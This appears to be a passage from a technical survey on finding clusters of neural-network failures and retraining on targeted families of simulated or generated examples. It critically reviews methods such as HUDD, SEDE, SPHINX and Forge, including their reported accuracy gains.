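Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed the grouping step, which they call HUDD. For each failing image, it calculates how much every neuron contributed to the network's answer. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it:

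Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) · Rₖ

Rₖ is the relevance of neuron *k* in the later layer, and zⱼₖ is neuron *j*'s contribution to it. In the simplest kind of layer, this contribution is *j*'s activation times the connection weight, counting only positive weights. The relevances of all the neurons in one layer form a "heatmap" of the network's internal activity.

HUDD treats two failing images as similar if their heatmaps are close. It starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union increases the variance least. One automatic criterion selects the number of clusters, and another selects the layer that gives the tightest clusters.

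One network classified the direction of a driver's gaze. Some of its clusters contained eyes with a barely visible pupil, and others contained gazes close to the boundary between two directions. In another cluster, the eyes looked straight ahead, and the network had no output label for that direction. More such images would not have helped until someone added the label, as with the symbol-counting network that had no label for "seven".

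An engineer still has to look at the clusters and work out what they mean. An engineer who looked at five images from each would see only 1.5% to 23% of the failing images, depending on the task.

To check whether the clusters correspond to causes, Fahmy and colleagues used simulated images, whose settings they knew. They listed values likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the boundary between two classes, and counted the clusters concentrated near one of these values. About 87% of clusters met this criterion for gaze direction, 88% for head pose and 57% for deciding whether eyes were open. In two of the head-pose clusters that did not meet it, the common feature was visible white teeth, which the training images never showed and no setting on the list described.

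This check compares each cluster only with other failing images. It can show that the images in a cluster share a feature, but not how often the network handles other images with that feature correctly, which the error tables didn't show either.

For retraining, HUDD selects the images closest to the clusters from a large pool of new, unlabelled images. Engineers label them, and the network trains on them and all the original data. Fahmy and colleagues compared this with two baselines that used the same number of newly labelled images chosen at random. One trained on all of these images, and the other only on those the network got wrong. The figures are accuracies on the test set, averaged over ten runs for the retrained networks.

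| Task | Original | Better baseline | HUDD | Advantage of HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 0.43 |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 1.40 |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 1.40 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 0.30 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 0.37 |

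The largest gain was 30 percentage points, on facial landmarks, but randomly chosen images gave almost 29, so the clusters contributed little. The new images for that task and for head pose added two faces to the only six in the original training set, and these networks evidently needed the extra faces.

Even the small advantage of HUDD may be partly an artefact. The method forms its clusters from failures in the test set, and the final accuracy is measured on the same set. No test image enters the training data, but the clusters carry information about the contents of this test set, which random selection lacks. A separate test set would have removed the problem.

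### Searching on both sides of the boundary

HUDD leaves the engineer with groups of pictures. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, extended it into a method called SEDE, which converts each group into ranges of simulator settings. It works as follows:

1. HUDD clusters the real photographs on which the network fails.
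2. For each cluster, a genetic algorithm searches for simulator settings that give varied images belonging to it. The algorithm keeps a population of 25 settings, alters and recombines them, and retains the better ones. An image belongs to the cluster if its heatmap is no further from the cluster's most central image than the cluster's outermost member is.
3. A second search looks for a failing image close to each of these.
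4. A third search looks for a passing image as close as possible to each failing one.
5. A rule-learning algorithm finds conditions on the settings that separate the failing images from the passing ones.
6. The simulator generates 50 new images for each cluster from these conditions, and the network trains on them.

The fourth step adds passing cases, which error tables lack, just across the boundary, where they are most informative. A resulting rule might be that the network fails when the head turns more than 50 degrees to one side.

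Choosing such close neighbours can make the rule too broad. Suppose the network fails when a head is both turned sideways and tilted up. The heads in the nearest passing images will probably be tilted up too, so tilt doesn't help separate the two groups and the algorithm leaves it out of the rule. The region would then include level heads, on which the network may do well. SEDE corrects for this by restricting each omitted setting to the range found among the failing images.

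The sample of passing images is also unrepresentative by design, so the failure rate inside a region has to be measured on new images. Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 for each cluster. They worked with three driver-monitoring networks, using simulators from IEE, a company that makes in-car sensors. Two classify head pose, one with a simple simulator and the other with a more realistic one. The third locates 27 landmarks on the face.

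| Network | Clusters described | Failure rate, random simulated images | Failure rate, inside the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 7 of 10 | 13.0% | 20.2% to 93.8% |
| Head pose, realistic simulator | 10 of 11 | 14.8% | 33.4% to 66.0% |
| Facial landmarks, simple simulator | 9 of 10 | 56.8% | 60.8% to 98.0% |

In 25 of the 26 regions, the failure rate differed from that of random images by a statistically significant amount. But the rate varies a lot between regions. In the weakest region for the simple head-pose simulator, the network fails on a fifth of the images, not far above the rate for random ones.

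SEDE could not describe the other five clusters. For four of them, the search found no simulated image that belonged to the cluster. For the fifth, it found no failing image, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. The 26 clusters that SEDE did describe, out of 31, may cover more or less than 84% of the failures, because clusters differ in size and a region need not include every failure of its type. Fahmy and colleagues don't measure the share of failures covered, which would be hard to do for real photographs.

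The search is slow. The three searches together took an average of 80 hours with the simple simulator and 400 hours with the realistic one, which needs 100 seconds for each image.

The retraining results are much stronger than those of HUDD alone. These are accuracies on real photographs, averaged over ten repetitions for the retrained networks, with the same number of new simulated images for each method:

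| Network | Original | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% |
| Head pose, realistic simulator | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% |
| Facial landmarks, simple simulator | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% |

SEDE beat the better alternative by 6 to 10 points in every case. It gained most with the realistic simulator, which has 23 kinds of adjustable parameter and renders more detailed faces.

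Several features of the experiment may exaggerate the gains. In each repetition, Fahmy and colleagues retrained the network three times and kept the version with the best accuracy on the test set. This inflates the gain over the original network, but the comparison between methods is reasonably fair because they did it for every method. The clusters again came from failures in the same test set, which favours SEDE and HUDD over random images. The head-pose test consists of 500 photographs of one person, so a network that learned to handle that person's face would do well on it.

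A more basic weakness of random images as a control is that they contain fewer failures. With the simple head-pose simulator, the network fails on 13% of random images, or about 45 out of 350. Inside the SEDE regions, it fails on half the images on average, or about 175 out of 350. The advantage might therefore come from having more failures of *any* kind. Showing that the regions matter would require a control group with 175 failures drawn from all over the parameter space.

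The lower accuracies with random images and HUDD may be a result of discarding most of the original simulated images. Retraining kept all the original real photographs but only 5% of the simulated images, to stop the simulated ones from dominating. This may have harmed the networks, and the new images may then have made up for the loss to different degrees.

### Explanations as a guide to new scenarios

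A driving network makes a sequence of decisions, and the cause of a crash may be a late reaction that no single frame reveals. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, address such failures with a system that first tries to explain a failure and then generates new scenarios from the explanation. For every frame of a simulated drive, it computes an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the image influenced the network's decision, and three numbers:

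- **Mismatch** is the share of the attribution that falls outside the regions relevant to driving, such as lanes and other vehicles.
- **Uncertainty** measures how much the steering, throttle and braking vary when the network processes the same frame several times with small random disturbances. The measure is entropy, −Σ p log p, where *p* is the share of runs whose output falls in a given interval.
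- **Instability** is the size of the change in the controls since the previous frame.

SPHINX uses a weighted sum of the three to pick out the frames that seem most closely connected with the failure, then groups them with the frames around them. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, labels the behaviour in each group as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and describes what went wrong. A language model then plans new scenarios that should provoke the same fault. The system discards or repairs scenarios that break the laws of physics, contain traffic that breaks the rules or won't run. The network trains on the resulting scenarios together with its original data, and the cycle can repeat.

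The limits of the family therefore come from a language model's plan. The plan does not define an explicit region of *M*, so nobody can calculate the region's failure rate or coverage. The evidence for the method is the performance of the retrained networks. Do and colleagues tested four driving networks in five kinds of dangerous situation, including sudden braking ahead and a vehicle on the wrong side of the road. They compared SPHINX with ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, which also use language models to write driving scenarios but do not analyse the network's internal workings. The table shows the percentage of test scenarios each network completed without an infraction.

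| Driving network | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22.1% | 41.9% | 57.5% | 85.7% |
| TransFuser | 31.0% | 49.8% | 65.3% | 88.3% |
| TCP | 37.1% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
| RAP-ResNet | 30.8% | 52.9% | 68.2% | 92.1% |

The test set pooled scenarios from all three methods, so each method had an advantage on the test scenarios that resembled its own training scenarios. If each method contributed a third of the set, that advantage can't explain the whole result, because even with a perfect score on the SPHINX scenarios, the retrained RAP-ResNet would have had to complete about 88% of the others to reach 92.1% overall. But the paper gives no breakdown by method, and if most of the test scenarios came from SPHINX, the advantage could be large.

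The number of test scenarios is also unknown. All twenty individual success rates for SPHINX are close to 80%, 87%, 93% or 100%, as they would be with about 15 scenarios of each kind. Then a single scenario could account for a 7-point difference between situations, although the gaps in the averages would still be too large to be due to chance.

To check whether the attribution maps were correct, Do and colleagues covered the regions that the maps marked as most important in one sequence of 13 frames. The network's steering changed clearly, at least in the earlier frames, while covering the same number of randomly placed patches made almost no difference. This is decent evidence that the marked regions influenced the steering in that sequence. Random patches are an easy comparison, though, because many of them probably fall on sky or empty road. Covering other vehicles or lane markings that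 the maps did not pick out would be a harder test.

It also tests only the maps, while the new scenarios depend on the critic's account of what went wrong. One of the paper's examples suggests that this account can be inaccurate. A car approached on the wrong side of the road, and the network crashed into it. The diagnosis lists four faults, including that the network wavered between directions. But the recorded steering hardly moved until the last moment, with values between −0.001 and 0.005 on a scale where a full turn is 1. The throttle stayed slightly open until the final frame, when the network braked as hard as it could. The network therefore did not waver, though it did react too late, as the diagnosis also states.

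The instability measure is misleading in the same example. It is almost zero while the car drives towards the collision and jumps to about 1 when the network finally brakes, so it is highest for the only sensible action in the sequence. SPHINX also passes the preceding frames to the critic, which may be why the late reaction still appeared in the diagnosis.

After retraining, the network released the throttle and braked early. In a second example, a vehicle turned across the car's path. The original network kept the throttle almost fully open and barely braked, while the retrained one slowed down and steered away over the same frames. The scenarios were useful, but an inaccurate explanation can still lead to useful scenarios, because any reasonable set of scenes with a car on the wrong side of the road might teach a network to brake for one.

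Do and colleagues did not test SPHINX without its explanations, so their results don't show how much the explanations contribute. One test would be to give the critic the same video and control data but no attribution maps or uncertainty figures. A better test would be to keep the video and control data but use maps and figures from a different failure. If the retrained networks still completed about 90% of the test scenarios, the improvement would have to come from something else, such as training on situations in which this network had crashed.

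## Families written by language models when there is no simulator

In SPHINX, a language model plans the new scenarios, but a driving simulator still draws the scenes and records every vehicle's position. Most text tasks have no simulator. A question about film actors has no distance or weather to vary, so it has no ready-made parameter space *M* in which to mark out a region. Labels are not automatic either, because no generator placed the right answer in the question. Yuan and Qian warn that a language model asked for variants of a failed example tends to return near-copies. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, made the examples look more varied without reliably making them more useful for training.

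One remedy is to find quantities that can serve as parameters. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) does this for agents, which are language models that do tasks by calling tools such as an airline's booking system. The method looks for task properties that correlate with failure and turns them into settings of the task generator. In the airline tasks, one such property was the number of actions that change a record. Agents failed more often on tasks that needed more of these actions (rank correlation 0.46).

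Such a count might only reflect how long or difficult a task is. The paper therefore measures how much information each property adds about failure once the task's general complexity is known. On another benchmark, the number of actions that read a record added 0.075 nats of information beyond the number of tools. A fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats, so the extra information is real but small.

Many conditions can only be described in words. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reduces 1,244 explained agent failures to 536 descriptions, such as that of an agent that plans a necessary call but never makes it. That is about two failures per description, so many descriptions are probably based on very few cases.

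### From two failures to one failure mode

Yuan and Qian's system, Forge, also describes failures in words and uses the descriptions to write new tasks. Its main purpose is to improve a prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives with each task. Forge runs the model on small batches of training tasks, and two components use every imperfect result. One proposes a better prompt. The other files the failure under a "failure mode", which consists of a short description of what went wrong, without names or other details, and the failed runs that support it. If no existing mode fits, it creates a new one or rewords an old one.

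Two of the failures come from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. In one, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed one. In the other, it had to accept all pending requests from roommates and coworkers on Venmo, a payment app, and it accepted two out of ten. Both times, the agent read only the default page of results and treated it as the whole list. Forge classified both failures as "incomplete paginated search".

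This mode serves as a root cause and defines a family of tasks, in any app, where the relevant items span more than one page. Rewording the Spotify task would have changed only the genre or the number of followers.

Fremont and colleagues tested their diagnosis by varying the scene around the Dominator, but Forge runs no such experiments. It never reruns the Spotify task with all the artists on one page to see whether the failure disappears. This hardly matters for the Spotify failure, because the record of the agent's actions shows that it never requested a second page. A wrong answer to a legal question comes with no such record of its cause, so Forge's description of that failure is closer to a guess.

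Forge writes new tasks when 15 steps of prompt search have not improved performance on a separate set of validation tasks. It runs at most three or four rounds, each allowing 10 or 25 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Modes with more failures get proportionally more attempts, and this allocation is the closest thing in Forge to the distribution *P*. For each attempt, the generator receives one of the failed runs and the description of the mode.

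### Four kinds of variant

The generator also receives an instruction to write one of four kinds of variant. Yuan and Qian illustrate them with a failure on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The question asked which actor played Marty McFly in the *Back to the Future* films and co-hosted a particular Emmy Awards ceremony. The program answered "Michael J. Fox". The benchmark accepted only "Michael Andrew Fox", and Forge named the mode "noncanonical answer text". It then wrote these four questions:

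| Kind | Purpose | New question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | The same correction applies in a new setting | Biographical name, in full, of a certain ceremony's host, who was also Agent J in *Men in Black* | Willard Carroll Smith II |
| Negative | A similar question where the correction would be wrong | Professional name of the Oscars host who was born Caryn Elaine Johnson | Whoopi Goldberg |
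| Boundary | One changed condition reverses the answer | The original Emmy clues, but asking for the name the actor uses professionally | Michael J. Fox |
| Stress | The correction must survive distractions | Full name of the musician who wrote "Manic Monday" as "Christopher", with added articles on other people called Prince | Prince Rogers Nelson |

The positive and stress questions belong to the family. The negative and boundary questions lie just outside it, like the passing images that SEDE collects next to each failing one. Without those outside questions, a program could over-correct and pass every new example by always giving the name on the birth certificate.

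The example has a weakness. As Yuan and Qian describe it, the original question does not ask for a full name, but the positive and stress questions do. A program could answer all four new questions correctly by following their wording and still reply "Michael J. Fox" to the original. Most people would accept that reply, so the fault may lie in the benchmark's label. A pipeline that treats every mismatch with the label as a failure will generate families for such cases too.

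There are too few attempts for the four kinds to map out the neighbourhood of each failure mode, although Yuan and Qian describe them as doing so. Forge rotates through the kinds, so a mode needs at least four attempts to get all of them. Before the first round on AppWorld, the memory held 21 modes and the round allowed 10 attempts, so at most two modes could get all four kinds and at least 11 got no attempts. On HotPotQA there were 19 modes and 25 attempts, so at most six modes could get all four kinds.

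### Checking labels that a model wrote

A model trained on a wrong label learns the error, so Forge passes each new example to a verifier, a second agent with the same tools. On HotPotQA, both agents can search Wikipedia. The verifier separately decides whether the example is *valid*, meaning it has the required form and a correct answer, and whether it is *faithful*, meaning it matches both the failure mode and the requested kind of variant. Only examples that are both valid and faithful enter the training data.

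On four benchmarks that Yuan and Qian report in full, the generator made 270 attempts and Forge admitted 234 examples. The share of attempts admitted ranged from 73% on competition mathematics to 98% on AppWorld. Eleven attempts failed for technical reasons such as malformed output. The verifier rejected the other 25: nine only as invalid, seven only as unfaithful, and nine as both. The invalid examples mostly had wrong answers or incomplete evidence.

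These figures do not show how many wrong labels the verifier missed. It judged 18 of the 259 examples it checked, about 7%, to be invalid. That could mean that 7% were wrong and it caught them all, or that 14% were wrong and it caught half. In the second case, about 7.5% of the examples that passed would still have wrong labels. The verifier may have missed errors because the same model, GPT-5.5, wrote and checked the examples and could make the same mistake twice. Its instructions also require a concrete problem before it rejects anything. Yuan and Qian inspected a tenth of the generated examples by hand, but they were looking for overlap with the validation and test questions, and they report no independent human check of the answers.

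Agent tasks can be checked more reliably, because a computer can carry out the proposed solution. *CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) runs every new task in its environment before training on it. It keeps a task if the run succeeds, or if the run fails but still earns a positive reward. The second rule lets in some tasks that nobody has shown to be solvable. Even a successful run doesn't show that the instruction is clear or that it asks for what the solution does.

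### What the new examples add to a prompt

In its main experiments, Forge never changes the model's weights. It uses the new tasks only to expose further failures, which it then uses to rewrite the prompt. Yuan and Qian tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with Forge's components added one at a time and averaged the scores over eight benchmarks.

| Version | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 55.66 | |
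| With prompt search | 64.17 | +8.51 |
| With new tasks based on random training tasks | 62.38 | −1.79 |
| With failure memory | 68.24 | +5.86 |
| With the four kinds of variant | 72.18 | +3.94 |

About half of the total gain comes from prompt search, which needs no new data. Adding randomly based tasks did not help, so the rest of the gain can't come just from having more examples.

Most of the benchmarks have around 100 test items. Chance in the test items alone would give the difference between two rows a standard error of about 2 points, or less if both versions tend to fail on the same items. Variation between runs adds to this error, and the table has only one score per version. The drop of 1.79 is therefore not evidence that random tasks do harm. The gain from failure memory is fairly certain, and the gain from the four kinds is likely but less certain.

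Yuan and Qian did not test the four kinds separately. The 3.94 points could come mostly from the negative and boundary questions, or from giving the generator any set of varied instructions. A version with only positive variants would have shown whether examples outside the family are worth generating.

### From prompts to weights

Yuan and Qian tested retraining separately, on three of the benchmarks. They trained one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the same examples plus those Forge had written.

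The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each question the model writes several answers, here eight, and an automatic scorer gives each a reward *r*. The training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / standard deviation(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are over the eight answers to that question. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect. The useful questions are those the model sometimes gets right, which is one reason to expect that examples written around its weaknesses would help.

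| Benchmark | Training examples | Score, original data | Score, with Forge data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 100 → 180 | 57 | 65 |
| FiNER-139 (labelling figures in financial reports) | 200 → 293 | 69 | 73 |
| LawBench (predicting criminal charges) | 200 → 288 | 43 | 51 |

Each test had 100 questions. If the two copies' answers were independent, a gain of 8 points on one test would be only a little more than one standard error, and the average gain of 6.7 points across the three tests would be about 1.7 standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both copies answered the same questions, and the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

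A more serious problem is that Yuan and Qian did not isolate the effect of dataset size. Both copies trained for 100 steps, which covered 800 questions counting repeats. On HotPotQA, this meant about eight passes through the original data but only four and a half through the enlarged data. Less repetition could reduce overfitting regardless of what the new questions were about. Yuan and Qian could have separated the effect of size from that of content by adding 80 ordinary HotPotQA questions instead, since the pool from which they drew their 100 holds thousands more.

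### Retraining on diagnosed errors, with the amount of data fixed

Training a model on new examples based on its own errors predates Forge. *LLM2LLM* (2024) generated new examples from those a model had got wrong, and *DISCERN* (2024) summarised groups of errors in words before generating examples. Some later studies also keep the amount of training data equal in their comparisons, which Forge's weight training did not.

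*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) retrained small language models on competition mathematics. A scoring model picked out questions on which a small model's reasoning looked weak. A stronger model, the teacher, then identified the skills missing from each answer, choosing from a fixed list. The new training set emphasised those skills, using either existing questions or new ones written by the teacher. The teacher also supplied the answers, and the method kept a new question only if at least two of the teacher's responses agreed. This check removes careless errors but would miss a mistake that the teacher makes consistently.

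One of their examples shows why the diagnosis matters. A question about an ellipse asked for a constant *k*. The student handled the geometry correctly and reached the equation

√(k − 1) / √k = 1 / √k

which gives k = 2. It then simplified the equation wrongly and concluded that any *k* would do. A method that looks for similar questions produced another question about ellipses, a topic the student had already mastered here. The skill-based method produced an equation to solve.

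He and colleagues compared the two approaches using training sets of about 9,500 examples each. The table shows average scores over nine mathematics tests.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.5 | 39.4 |
| Existing questions on similar topics | 32.8 | 41.6 |
| New questions on similar topics | 33.0 | 41.6 |
| Existing questions on missing skills | 36.5 | 44.1 |
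| New questions on missing skills | 37.2 | 44.6 |

Targeting the missing skill instead of the topic added 2.5 to 4.2 points, while writing new questions instead of selecting existing ones added at most 0.7. When a large pool of checked examples is available, most of the benefit seems to come from diagnosing the missing skill, and an engineer can avoid generated labels by selecting from the pool. Two of the nine tests have only 30 questions each, so one question is worth 3.3 points on either test. Without those two tests, the advantage of new skill-based questions over new topic-based ones for the Llama model falls from 4.2 points to 2.6.

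*DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the teacher, the model that writes the training examples, needs to see the student's errors. Across tasks in visual questions, mathematics and programming, students improved by an average of 4.60 points when the teacher saw their errors and 1.10 points when it saw random training examples instead. With a weaker model as the teacher, the improvement when it saw the errors fell to 0.77 points, so access to the errors does not make up for a teacher that writes poor examples.

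Sorting the errors by skill before showing them to the teacher did not always help. The average gain was 3.15 points, less than with an unsorted list. On mathematics, it worked no better than having the teacher write examples without seeing any errors. On the visual questions, Khan and colleagues also tried skill labels made by people, which raised the gain from 4.00 to 8.84 points, so the automatic labels were evidently limiting the gain. In a version with a hierarchy of skills, rare skills in mathematics generally improved less than common ones. This is a problem for repair, because a failure that survives ordinary training often involves something rare.

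The CoEvolve experiments changed an agent's weights and are closer to Forge's AppWorld failures. Yang and colleagues looked for tasks the agent had once completed but now failed, tasks it completed only sometimes, and unusual patterns of action. A language model explored the apps again from those points and turned what it found into new tasks. The agent averaged 43.29 over two benchmarks when trained on a fixed set of generated tasks, 45.43 with new tasks from random exploration, and 49.36 with new tasks guided by its failures. On AppWorld, guided exploration scored 5.35 points higher than random exploration, a difference of nine of the 168 test tasks.

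Two further comparisons gave different results. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) graded models' answers to financial and legal questions against lists of requirements, such as citing the right statute. It grouped similar requirements and selected the groups each model failed most often, ignoring groups with 30 or fewer requirements. This minimum excludes tiny groups like the regions that Kim and colleagues' rules produced. With 1,000 new examples per method, *CRAFT* had the best average score on financial tests for all four models and on legal tests for three, ahead of random generation and of grouping whole questions. Gupta and colleagues tested each trained model several times, which measures variation in its answers but not variation between training runs.

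*IndustryLLM* (2026) found almost no advantage in targeting a model's weaknesses. It compared 25,000 question-and-answer pairs aimed at weaknesses in industrial procurement with 25,000 drawn uniformly, using the same amount of text. The targeted version won 51.6% of the comparisons. *IndustryLLM* targeted subjects that the model answered badly but didn't investigate why, so it resembles the topic-based methods that did poorly in mathematics. The missing knowledge may also have been spread so widely that uniform sampling covered it well enough.

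### Generated photographs of a failing group

Engineers who have no simulator can now use image models to supply pictures. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repaired classifiers that decide whether a person in a photograph is wearing lipstick. They had 80,000 photographs for training and 20,000 for validation, with attributes such as hair colour recorded for each. They counted an attribute value as a fault if it appeared in less than 5% of images and accuracy on those images was more than one percentage point below the average. For one network, the faults included red hair, brown skin and a sad expression.

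Xu and colleagues made new pictures by editing real training photographs. They gave an image generator the outlines of the original, which kept the face and pose in place, and an instruction to add the chosen attributes. Each new picture kept the original's label, "lipstick" or "no lipstick". This partly avoids the near-copy problem, since every picture can start from a photograph of a different person.

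The original label stays correct only if the edit does not change the lips. So a vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about each picture, one for every intended attribute and one for lipstick, and Xu and colleagues discarded any picture with a wrong answer. About 70% of the lipstick pictures passed. The original label was still correct in over 98% of cases, and most rejections were for a wrong attribute. In one picture, for example, the generator had turned the background red instead of the hair.

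One vision-language model used as a checker accepted about 80% of the edits to facial expression and another accepted more than 95%, so at least one of them was often wrong. A person can check the images instead when there are few of them. In *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026), an annotator who knew the defects accepted or rejected every generated image. Those images were generated to add to scarce defect classes rather than to address a diagnosed group of errors.

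Adding 1,000 new pictures raised overall accuracy from 90.68% to 91.69% with the checker and to 91.35% without it. With 5,000 or 10,000 pictures, the checker changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. It had little to correct because nearly all the labels were already right.

The evidence that the repair corrected the diagnosed faults is weaker than it looks. After Xu and colleagues added 10,000 pictures, the network correctly classified eight more of the 621 red-haired people in the validation set. They also added pictures of red-haired people to the training data of another network, for which red hair was rare but not a fault, and its accuracy on red-haired people fell by 0.81 points, or five photographs. They take this small drop as a warning against adding data without a diagnosis.

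The number of faults in the first network fell from ten to four. However, chance alone would put a group of 1,000 validation images, the largest that counts as rare, a full point below the average about one time in seven, and smaller groups more often. Some of the ten may never have been faults, and some would probably have disappeared if Xu and colleagues had retrained the network on only the original photographs.

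## Mixing the family into the training data

An engineer has to decide how to combine the old training set with the new examples, whether these come from a simulator, a language model or an image editor. This means choosing how much of the training to devote to the family and whether its examples replace old ones or are added to them. The engineer also chooses how wide to make the family, and whether to train the network from random weights or continue from its current ones.

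### What the family's share costs the rest

Let *p* be the generic distribution of scenes and *f* the distribution of the family. If a share α of the training examples comes from the family, the training scenes follow the mixture

q = (1 − α)p + αf

A scene outside the family becomes 1 − α times as frequent as before. If the family is simply the part of *p* that lies in a region *R*, the frequency of each scene inside it changes by a factor of

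1 − α + α / share(*R*)

In the invented example used earlier to set a distance limit, 2% of random scenes had a car within 5 metres, 8% within 10 metres and 50% within 25 metres. If 10% of the training set came from one of these families and the rest were random scenes, that family's scenes would be 5.9, 2.15 or 1.1 times as frequent, respectively. The 5-metre family would change the training set a lot, though with images that resemble one another more, while the 25-metre family would hardly change it.

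If the training set has a fixed size, each family example replaces a generic one. A simple model shows how much this can hurt performance. Suppose difficult scenes make up 5% of the scenes in use, and the network's error rate on them is four times its rate on other scenes after training on equal numbers of both. Suppose also that the error rate on each kind of scene is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples of that kind, and that training on one kind doesn't reduce errors on the other.

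| Difficult scenes in training | Errors on difficult scenes | Errors on other scenes | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (generic) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% | 103% | 87% |
| 26% | 44% | 113% | 80% |
| 50% | 32% | 138% | 87% |
| 75% | 26% | 195% | 114% |

The best share of difficult scenes in this model is about a quarter, five times their natural frequency. At three quarters, the network is worse overall than with no emphasis. Real examples of one kind usually help somewhat with the other, so emphasizing difficult scenes reduces performance on ordinary ones less than it does in this model. If errors on the difficult scenes do more harm, the best share is higher.

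Adding the family's examples to the training data keeps all the old ones, but the network still sees each old example less often if the number of training steps stays the same. If the number of steps grows with the data, the new network trains for longer than the old one, and that alone may improve it.

*SynSur* (2026) compared replacing real photographs with generated images and adding generated images to them when training a network to find surface defects on industrial parts. It measured average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds for reporting a detection. With real photographs only, AP was 0.595. Replacing a quarter of them with generated images lowered it to 0.583, larger replacements lowered it further, and generated images alone gave 0.294. Adding an equal number of generated images to the full real set gave 0.606, but adding twice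 as many brought AP back towards the baseline. The gain of 0.011 is smaller than the variation between runs, but the drop to 0.294 is not. Replacement is risky when the new images are poorer than the ones they displace, and should do less harm when the same simulator makes both.

### Overlapping cars

Fremont and colleagues tested replacement on scenes in which one car partly hides another. As a baseline, they trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 screenshots from an existing collection, which was made by letting Grand Theft Auto V's AI drive around at random. They then replaced 250 of the screenshots with images from a short Scenic program that places a second car 4 to 10 metres behind the first, as seen from the camera, and far enough to one side to remain partly visible. The figures are averages over eight training runs.

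| Measure | Trained on 5,000 screenshots | Trained with 5% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, ordinary test (%) | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Precision, overlapping cars (%) | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Recall, ordinary test (%) | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
| Recall, overlapping cars (%) | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, the 6.1-point gain in precision on overlapping cars is about 2.5 standard errors. The gain in AP on overlapping cars is clearer, rising from 61.7% to 65.8%, which is more than four standard errors. AP stayed at 36% on the ordinary test, so a loss of much more than one point there is unlikely.

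However, the 250 new images also differed from the screenshots in that they came from Scenic and always showed two cars, like the images in the overlapping-car test. The network may have improved partly because it had now seen images of that type. A second experiment avoids this problem because Scenic made all of its images. Fremont and colleagues used a baseline of 1,000 images of two cars in any arrangement, replaced up to 30% of them with images of overlapping cars, and again trained eight networks on each mixture.

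| Share of overlapping-car images | Precision, any two cars (%) | Recall, any two cars (%) | Precision, overlapping cars (%) | Recall, overlapping cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 95.7 | 94.6 | 82.1 |
| 10% | 95.3 | 96.2 | 93.9 | 86.9 |
| 20% | 96.5 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 89.7 |
| 30% | 96.5 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 90.1 |

The share of overlapping cars that the network missed fell from 17.9% to 9.9%. The first 100 images of overlapping cars accounted for 4.8 points of that drop, the next 100 for 2.8 and the last 100 for 0.4, so replacing more than 20% of the ordinary images brought little further benefit. Performance on ordinary scenes did not get worse even when 300 of the 1,000 ordinary images were replaced. The network already did well on those scenes, so it probably needed fewer than 1,000 images of them, and it also learns what cars look like from images of two overlapping cars.

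This is the best evidence so far that giving a well-chosen family a modest share of the training data can help without visibly hurting other results. The networks trained on the same number of images, the runs were repeated, and the test of overlapping cars did not depend on which images an earlier network had got wrong.

### When the test consists of old failures

That last condition does not hold for the experiments of Dreossi and colleagues. They trained SqueezeDet on 1,500 generated road images, and it reached 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall in an ordinary test. They then searched for failures with four samplers: uniform random sampling, a Halton sequence, random sampling with a minimum distance between failures, and cross-entropy sampling, which shifts its draws towards failures already found. Each sampler supplied 1,500 failures, half for training and half for testing. This table gives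 the results on an equal mix of failures from the four samplers.

| Training data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,500 images | 64.1 | 76.3 |
| With cropped, flipped and blurred images | 69.9 | 81.4 |
| With 750 failures, uniform random | 77.0 | 88.2 |
| With 750 failures, Halton | 79.8 | 88.3 |
| With 750 failures, minimum distance | 76.7 | 88.2 |
| With 750 failures, cross-entropy | 78.4 | 78.7 |

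The Halton sequence did best overall. Cross-entropy sampling raised precision but barely improved recall, perhaps because it collected many failures of a similar kind.

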